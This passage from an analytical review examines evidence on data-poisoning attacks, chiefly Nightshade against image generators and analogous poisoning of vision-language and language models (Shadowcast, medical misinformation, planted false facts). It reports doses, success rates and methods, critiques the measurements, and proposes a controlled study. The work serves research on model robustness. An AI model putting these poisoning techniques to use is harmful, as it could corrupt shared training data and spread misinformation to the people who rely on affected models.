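Shan and colleagues used CLIP to decide which concepts are related, to classify the generated pictures and to score how well a model follows prompts in general. When researchers use the same model to define a relationship and to test for it, the model's errors can look like a finding. For example, CLIP may confuse pictures of two concepts that it places close together, and this confusion would look like bleed-through.

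The same problem affects the link between Alignment Difficulty and image quality. Ding and colleagues used CLIP both to calculate the difficulty of the training data and to judge whether the generated images were accurate, so errors shared by the two measurements could strengthen the correlation.

The pass mark can also make a moderate decline in how well pictures fit their prompts look like a collapse. The clean model's CLIP scores averaged 0.273 with a standard deviation of 0.028, and a picture passed if it scored above 0.236. If the scores follow a bell curve, lowering the average by 0.037, or 14%, would reduce the pass rate from about 90% to 50%.

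FID can miss damage that people notice. Ding and colleagues avoided it because earlier research had found it a poor guide to visual quality. When Wang and colleagues tested Nightshade, human judges considered 83% of pictures for ordinary prompts correct with 50 poisoned concepts, but only 59% with 500. Over the same range, FID improved slightly, from 22.1 to 21.6. The evidence that heavily poisoned SDXL models produce something close to noise is stronger because it includes alignment scores and example pictures as well as FID.

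### Two sizes for the same update

In the main text of the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues put the clean data in each update at 100,000 pairs. In the appendix, they put it at 50,000. The difference changes how strong an attack with 100 samples looks:

| | 100,000 clean pairs | 50,000 clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Poison fraction | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Clean pairs related to an average concept | 164 | 82 |
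| Per-concept share of the poison | 38% | 55% |

The discrepancy doesn't affect the models trained from scratch, but anyone who uses the results for finished models to estimate how much clean data would dilute an attack could be off by a factor of two.

### The case for small experiments

The experiments are small mainly because training takes so much computing time. Training one model from scratch on a million pairs took Shan and colleagues eight days on an A100 graphics card, so separate runs for all 121 concepts at a single dose would take 968 days on one card. The first Stable Diffusion took about 780 times as much computing time as one of these runs. The researchers note that no earlier poisoning attack on diffusion models had involved training from scratch.

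The small model was also a fair one to test, given its dataset. Its FID was 17.5 without poison, compared with 16.8 for a model trained on all 3.3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions. The other experiments that trained models from scratch on web images used even less data. The smallest, by Ding and colleagues, used 150,000 pairs.

The experiments are fairly realistic for companies that update public models on small datasets, which some online platforms offer as a service. They are much less realistic for a developer that trains a new model on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs.

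A more serious limitation is that most of the central results come from one laboratory. Shawn Shan, Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao co-wrote the papers on Nightshade, model implosion and adversarial mislabeling. The laboratory also distributes Nightshade to artists, so it has an interest in showing that the program works. The results are more credible because the attack succeeded on four models with different designs and the team released code for making the poison. Ding and colleagues used that code, but they also adopted some of the same training settings, so their results are only a partial check on the original ones.

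### Tests by other groups

*The Alignment Illusion* contains the most informative outside test of Nightshade. Its main subject is BadReward, an attack on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training in which developers adjust a model to produce pictures that people prefer. For comparison, the researchers also used Nightshade to poison ordinary fine-tuning of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, aiming to add an attribute to pictures whenever the prompt contained a certain word or phrase. Three vision-language models checked each picture, and the attribute counted as present if at least two detected it.

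| Prompt mentions | Attribute to add | SDXL, clean | SDXL, Nightshade | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic accident | blood | 3% | 44% | 5% | 84% |
| attractive lady | black skin | 2% | 45% | 2% | 92% |
| CEO | baldness | 5% | 75% | 9% | 67% |
| fruit | strawberries | 9% | 91% | 6% | 94% |
| cat | anime style | 4% | 50% | 0% | 52% |
| old | eyeglasses | 27% | 89% | 8% | 63% |

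Nightshade raised the rate in every case, to an average of 66% on SDXL and 75% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. This task is probably easier than replacing a concept. Strawberries are a correct response to "fruit", so clean pictures of fruit conflict with this poison less than clean pictures of dogs conflict with an attack that turns dogs into cats. But the measure is stricter than in the original experiments, because a garbled picture counts only if it shows the attribute.

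The results don't confirm that 100 samples are enough. The main text gives a poison fraction of 2% for a related set of fine-tuning runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which trained the model on up to 768 poison samples that openly showed the attribute. It doesn't give the dose for the Nightshade comparison or identify the encoder the researchers used to compute the alterations. The test therefore fills only part of the gap in evidence about Nightshade on newer encoders.

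*Customization under Fire* (2026) reports that Nightshade almost completely failed on LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on to modify its behavior. The researchers tried to make the add-on produce four kinds of content, including brand logos and bloody scenes, but that content appeared in 0% to 6% of pictures. The 6% was for logos, which already appeared in 4% of pictures without an attack.

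The training sets had 50 samples, 20% of them poisoned, so Nightshade apparently had ten poison samples, fewer than the smallest number for which Shan and colleagues report results. Simple poisoning without Nightshade's alterations did no better, at 0% to 1% in the three tasks with reported results. The researchers note that attacks designed for full fine-tuning on large datasets are not directly comparable in this setting. The failure therefore suggests a limit on where Nightshade works but doesn't contradict the original results.

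Wang and colleagues used a measure that requires the destination concept to appear. In their main dataset, human judges saw it in 82% to 88% of the pictures from models poisoned with Nightshade. However, the prompts contained trigger words, and only one person judged each picture. The sample was only 100 pictures per model, so the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points.

Parts of the results table also look unreliable, which is a reason to treat its exact figures with caution. EvilEdit's scores are identical on all three datasets, although the clean model's scores differ. On the main dataset, two of Nightshade's four FID values exactly match those of another attack. The stated CLIP threshold should reject a quarter of the clean model's pictures, but 96% pass, possibly because the researchers set the threshold on different pictures.

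Nightshade also worked easily with the standard encoder in the small test by Lee and colleagues. Several groups have thus reproduced the basic effect in some form, but none has repeated the experiments on a million pairs or the measurement behind the 2% ratio.

### Commercial models in use

Shan and colleagues tested only models that they trained or updated themselves, so their results don't show an effect on a deployed commercial model. The 250,000 downloads of Nightshade show strong interest, but not that any poisoned pictures entered a training set. Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI knew about the work before publication, so they had time to prepare.

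If no one has documented a successful attack on a commercial model, how much that matters depends on how likely a success would be to become public. Call that probability $d$. The lack of a public case then changes the odds that a successful attack has happened as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times(1-d)$$

For a common word in a popular service, $d$ should be high, because many users would notice if they asked for dogs and got cats. If $d$ were 90%, the odds would fall to a tenth. For a little-known painter, $d$ might be only 10%, and the odds would barely change. $d$ would also be low if a developer found the damage before release and quietly discarded the model. A lack of public cases would therefore be fairly good evidence that no one has poisoned a common word in a major service, but poor evidence about rare concepts or discarded models.

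Outside researchers can look for sudden changes by giving the same prompts to successive versions of a service. However, a bad result could also come from ordinary gaps in the training data, and researchers without access to that data would struggle to link the result to poison.

*Customization under Fire* tested a different attack on live services by uploading tampered add-on models to Civitai and Liblib, two platforms for sharing and running such models. The add-ons passed the platforms' checks and produced the planted content. This attack needs no scraper, because users download or run the tampered add-on directly.

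Commercial training now also includes RLHF, which was missing from the Nightshade experiments. *The Alignment Illusion* surveyed 14 image generators and found that every model released since August 2025 with a public technical report had gone through RLHF. In an experiment from the same paper, Stable Diffusion 3.5 was poisoned so that prompts for "joker" produced Donald Trump. The effect gradually faded during RLHF with clean feedback. That training used varied prompts about jokers, so it targeted the poisoned concept, and general RLHF might remove less of the poison.

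### A decisive study

A more conclusive experiment would assign concepts to treatments at random within the same model. Researchers could choose 100 concepts that cover a wide range of frequencies and are far enough apart in text space to limit bleed-through. They would then assign 20 to each of these groups:

| Group | Added pictures | Added captions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | none | none | ordinary failures and general damage |
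| Shuffled captions | random pictures from the dataset | about the concept | harm from wrong pictures with no common subject |
| Mismatched captions | photographs of the destination concept | about the concept | ordinary mismatched-caption poison |
| Typical pictures | generated pictures of the destination concept | chosen by Nightshade's method | the effect of consistent samples |
| Optimized poison | altered pictures of the poisoned concept | chosen by Nightshade's method | the full Nightshade attack |

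At 100 samples per concept in the last four groups, the added pairs would make up about 0.8% of a dataset of one million pairs. Comparing the resulting model with a matching one trained without the added pairs would show whether they had caused any general damage to the untouched concepts.

The researchers would repeat the experiment with 10 million and 100 million pairs, keeping the number of poison samples constant in one series and the poison fraction constant in another. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which used false text to attack the training of CLIP-style models, attack success at a constant poison fraction rose quickly as the dataset grew, then leveled off once there were enough poison samples. Without the constant-number series, the researchers could therefore mistake the effect of more poison samples for an effect of dataset size.

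The series with a constant number of poison samples could be modeled on the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, who repeated runs with three random seeds to see how much chance affected the results. Halder and colleagues found that language models' sensitivity to poison can change during training, so the researchers should also test several versions of each image generator saved during training.

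Such a study would be expensive but feasible. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, three runs at each size would take about 64,000 A100 hours. At the hourly price implied by the figures for the first Stable Diffusion model, that would cost about $256,000, less than half the cost of training that model. The series with a constant poison fraction and the clean comparison models would cost several hundred thousand dollars more.

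The runs with 10 million pairs would be cheap enough to compare web captions, machine-written captions and a mixture of the two. Before training, the researchers would apply the usual filters, remove duplicates and resize the pictures, counting how many poison samples remained after each step. To make the attack realistic, a separate team would prepare the poison without knowing which image encoder or captioner the developers would use. The researchers would also test the models before and after RLHF.

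Raters who don't know which concepts were poisoned would judge whether each picture shows the poisoned concept, the destination concept or neither, and whether it is usable. An automatic classifier unrelated to CLIP would provide a second measurement.

The analysis should treat each concept, rather than each picture, as one test of the attack. A thousand pictures are enough to estimate one model's failure rate for "dog" to within about three percentage points, but they don't measure how the attack would work on "alien". If failure rates varied between concepts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 20 concepts would have a margin of error of about nine points. Results from the largest dataset would still have to be extrapolated by a factor of six to reach the size of LAION-Aesthetic, which is much safer than extrapolating by a factor of 600.

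## The same weakness in language and vision-language models

The sparsity argument may also apply to language models and to vision-language models, which take a picture as input and answer in text. Both learn from web data in which most subjects are rare, and nothing in the argument is specific to generating images. If it holds for them, sparsity is a general weakness of models trained on scraped data.

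The general claim is that an attack on one topic depends on the clean data about that topic, not on the size of the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus of $N$ documents contains $n_c$ clean documents about a topic, and an attacker adds $n$ false ones. According to the claim, the attack success rate is a function of only two of these numbers:

$$\text{success} = A(n,\, n_c)$$

It rises with $n$, falls with $n_c$ and doesn't depend on $N$. The same amount of poison should therefore do more damage to a rare topic than to a common one, and adding data about other subjects should protect neither.

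The claim carries over to another kind of model only if most topics are sparse in its training data, an attacker can tie poison to one of them, and training fails to correct the resulting falsehood from related knowledge. The last condition is the most doubtful for language models, because texts about embassies, elections and railways all imply that Paris is the capital of France, even if they never state it.

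### Making a model misread a picture

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) attacks vision-language models with a method much like Nightshade, except that the target model interprets images instead of generating them. In one attack, the poisoned concept is Donald Trump and the destination concept is Joe Biden. The attacker alters a photograph of Biden, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, so that the model's vision encoder maps it close to a photograph of Trump. The accompanying text names Biden, so training on such pairs teaches the model to answer "Joe Biden" when shown a photograph of Trump.

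Xu and colleagues mixed 5 to 200 of these samples into 3,500 clean image descriptions and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. With 50 samples, the attack on Trump succeeded more than 95% of the time, and one that made the model mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light succeeded more than 80% of the time. With 30 samples, the success rate was still over 60%. An attack counted as successful only if the answer named the destination concept and left out the poisoned one, which is a stricter measure than the one for Nightshade. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed.

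Two other attacks changed a judgment instead of a name. One made the model describe junk food as healthy. The other made it describe playing video games as good for physical health, but this result is harder to interpret because the clean model already did so for about half of the test pictures.

The study doesn't report how many of the 3,500 clean pairs concerned the poisoned concepts. If warning lights were as common as "dog" is in LAION-Aesthetic, three or four pairs would concern them. The poison was probably opposed by almost no clean data on the same concepts, as in small updates of image generators. *Shadowcast* shows that an attacker can target one topic in a vision-language model, but it doesn't test whether common topics are harder to poison.

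The attack was also easier because LLaVA's fine-tuning leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so the poison had a fixed target. Poison computed with two other models was weaker but still worked in most cases. Three of the four attacks survived JPEG compression of the training images. This makes it more plausible that Nightshade's alterations would too, although they target a different kind of encoder.

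The closest work on video appears to be *BadVideo* (2025), which fine-tunes a text-to-video model so that a trigger in the prompt produces videos with malicious content. Ordinary captions don't contain the trigger, so the attack doesn't show whether a few hundred poisoned clips could change what the model generates for "dog". None of these studies covers audio, so extending the claim to music or speech generators would rely only on analogy.

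### Medical misinformation in a large corpus

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They mixed false medical articles into the Pile, a public text collection, and trained language models on it from scratch. The team poisoned only models it trained itself, although NYU Langone, the lead researchers' institution, describes the attack as aimed at popular models such as GPT-4.

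In a model with 4 billion parameters, the lowest dose of poisoned text that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training text. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. The model trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about a million tokens, or about 1,700 articles of average length. GPT-3.5 wrote 50,000 false articles for less than $100.

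Unlike Xu and colleagues, the medical team measured topic frequency, by counting exact mentions of each medical concept in the Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while names of specific drugs were among the rarest. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* gives an average of well over 200,000 mentions per topic across 60 topics.

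These counts show how a dose as small as 0.001% can be a substantial share of a model's training data on one subject. If the false articles all concerned one topic of average frequency, there would be roughly one for every 115 mentions of that topic in the Pile. This ratio is only a rough guide, since one article can mention its topic many times.

The training data also contained genuine medical text, most of it from the research database PubMed, but this evidently didn't cancel the falsehoods. After training, Alber and colleagues told a poisoned model to follow the best evidence, gave it relevant abstracts from a set of 23 million, and fine-tuned another poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these steps significantly reduced harmful answers. The tests were small, however, and the models may have made poor use of this help because they had not learned to follow instructions.

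At higher doses, poisoned models also gave more harmful answers about medical concepts that nobody had attacked. This resembles bleed-through, though the models may also have learned more generally to write like the false articles. These experiments don't establish how the required dose changes with how often a concept appears in the training data. Testing this would require comparing equal doses for a common condition and a rarely mentioned drug.

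### Famous subjects and obscure ones

In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) compared ten pairs of subjects, each with one famous and one obscure subject from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They changed a single fact in texts about each subject, for example moving Nvidia's founding from 1993 to 1990. They then turned the texts into questions and answers and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them.

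With 200 poison samples, the rate of wrong answers about the changed fact rose by 34.9 percentage points for famous subjects and 53.6 points for obscure ones. Obscure subjects needed about 40% fewer samples for the same damage.

The direction of the difference fits the sparsity claim, but the difference is smaller than it would be if poisoning required a fixed share of each topic's training data. In that case, if a famous company had 100 times as much clean text as an obscure one, the obscure company would need 99% fewer poison samples. The likely reason is that clean data from the original training offers only weak resistance, as it does in image generators that are already trained. The gap in clean text is unknown, because Peng and colleagues judged popularity by Google searches and Wikipedia page views instead of counting training documents.

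They also diluted the poison with up to 99 times as much clean Wikipedia text, most of it about other subjects. Obscure subjects were still easier to poison, but the damage to them stayed below about 40 points. Unrelated text therefore seems to have given some protection, contrary to the strict form of the claim. Training on ordinary text may help keep the weights close to where they started.

In fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues, however, clean data strengthened a triggered attack, but only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poison. When general instruction data replaced those examples, the model almost never showed the planted behavior, so the kind of clean data a developer adds can matter more than the amount.

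Damage spread more from famous subjects than from obscure ones. Errors about AMD rose by about 15 points when errors about its competitor Nvidia rose by about 42, but errors about an obscure subject's neighbors rose by less than 7.5 points even when errors about the subject itself rose by about 65. Poisoning Nvidia and AMD together did about 26% more damage than poisoning Nvidia alone, while poisoning obscure subjects together did not add damage in this way.

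Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores well-known facts redundantly and links them to many others. These links would help the model recover a damaged fact, but would also spread damage to related facts. Consistent with this, larger models resisted poisoning better than smaller ones from the same families.

### True and false statements in competition

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, controlled the competing clean data more closely than the other studies. They continued training Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 facts, each with a true and a false version, and varied the share of false texts. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, 27% to 33% of the time at 50%, and over 55% of the time at 90% or more.

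Between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version. Of the remaining answers, roughly 7% to 14% were false when a tenth of the texts were false, and 36% to 51% were false when half were. A false text therefore had about as much influence as a true one. By the same kind of estimate, one Nightshade sample had more influence than 100 clean ones combined.

The difference supports the idea that consistency makes poison strong. In Churina and colleagues' corpus, the true texts were as uniform and as focused on the fact as the false ones, so the attacker had no advantage. Captioned web pictures are much more varied. Other work on language models also supports the idea. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts by fine-tuning on invented documents and found that consistency across documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered more than how credible the sources looked.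 Peng and colleagues did more damage by changing the same fact in every text than by scattering errors.

The corpus contained only these facts, so the per-topic share and the poison fraction were the same number. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two matters. Concrete, frequently mentioned facts also shifted more than specialized ones, which goes against the sparsity claim. But the researchers give no frequency counts, and a handful of unusual facts could produce this pattern in a set of 52.

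Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences that did compete with ordinary web text, but they didn't count how often that text mentioned the brands. They suggest that languages with little text online may be especially exposed, since an attacker could supply a larger share of it. That would be sparsity across a whole language, but they didn't test the idea.

### One fact, many uses

A poisoned image generator drew the wrong thing for hundreds of different prompts because they all contained the same word. A language model can use a fact without anyone asking for it directly, and poisoning may not affect all of those uses.

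In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this with a guessing game. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A program then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and chose from eight cities the one that best fitted the answers.

When prompted directly for the capital, the models preferred the false one in 96% to 100% of cases. Yet in the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after comparable training on true statements. The game can end with the right capital despite one wrong answer, which hides some of the damage. But even on single questions that separated the two cities, the smallest model favored the answer matching the false capital only 42% of the time, compared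 with 27% to 29% after truthful training.

The program's accuracy with Gemma-2-9B also fell from 88% to 62%, and most of the additional errors were cities other than the planted capital.

In a second experiment, on a less familiar subject, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages from Facebook posts that exaggerated arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Afterward, 15 of the model's 36 answers included claims of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, although most of the prompts never mentioned arson. The story may have spread so easily because a model has probably learned far less that contradicts it than it has learned about Paris, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove this.

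Text also lacks the independent check that an image provides for its caption. A captioner can discard the word "dog" when the picture shows a cat, but a program that rewrites web text has only the text and what it learned in training. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of false claims.

The studies differ most in the two things a test of sparsity needs, which are a measure of topic frequency and clean data that competes with the poison:

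| Study | Topic frequency | Clean data about the topic during poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | not reported | probably very little |
| Alber and colleagues | counted in the training corpus | yes |
| Peng and colleagues | estimated from searches and page views | little or none |
| Churina and colleagues | not counted | yes, in controlled shares |
| Graf and colleagues | not counted | yes |
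| Tian and Rizoiu | not varied | none for the altered capitals |

Outside image generators, there is good evidence that a small, consistent set of samples can change what a model outputs about one topic and leave its general performance nearly intact. There is some evidence that obscure subjects are easier to poison, but little that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to a topic's clean data. The nearly constant number of samples needed to plant a hidden trigger doesn't test this proportional rule, because a trigger has no clean data. The rule may fit best where a model learns a subject from separate, similar examples, such as pictures of dogs, and worst where many different statements support the same fact.
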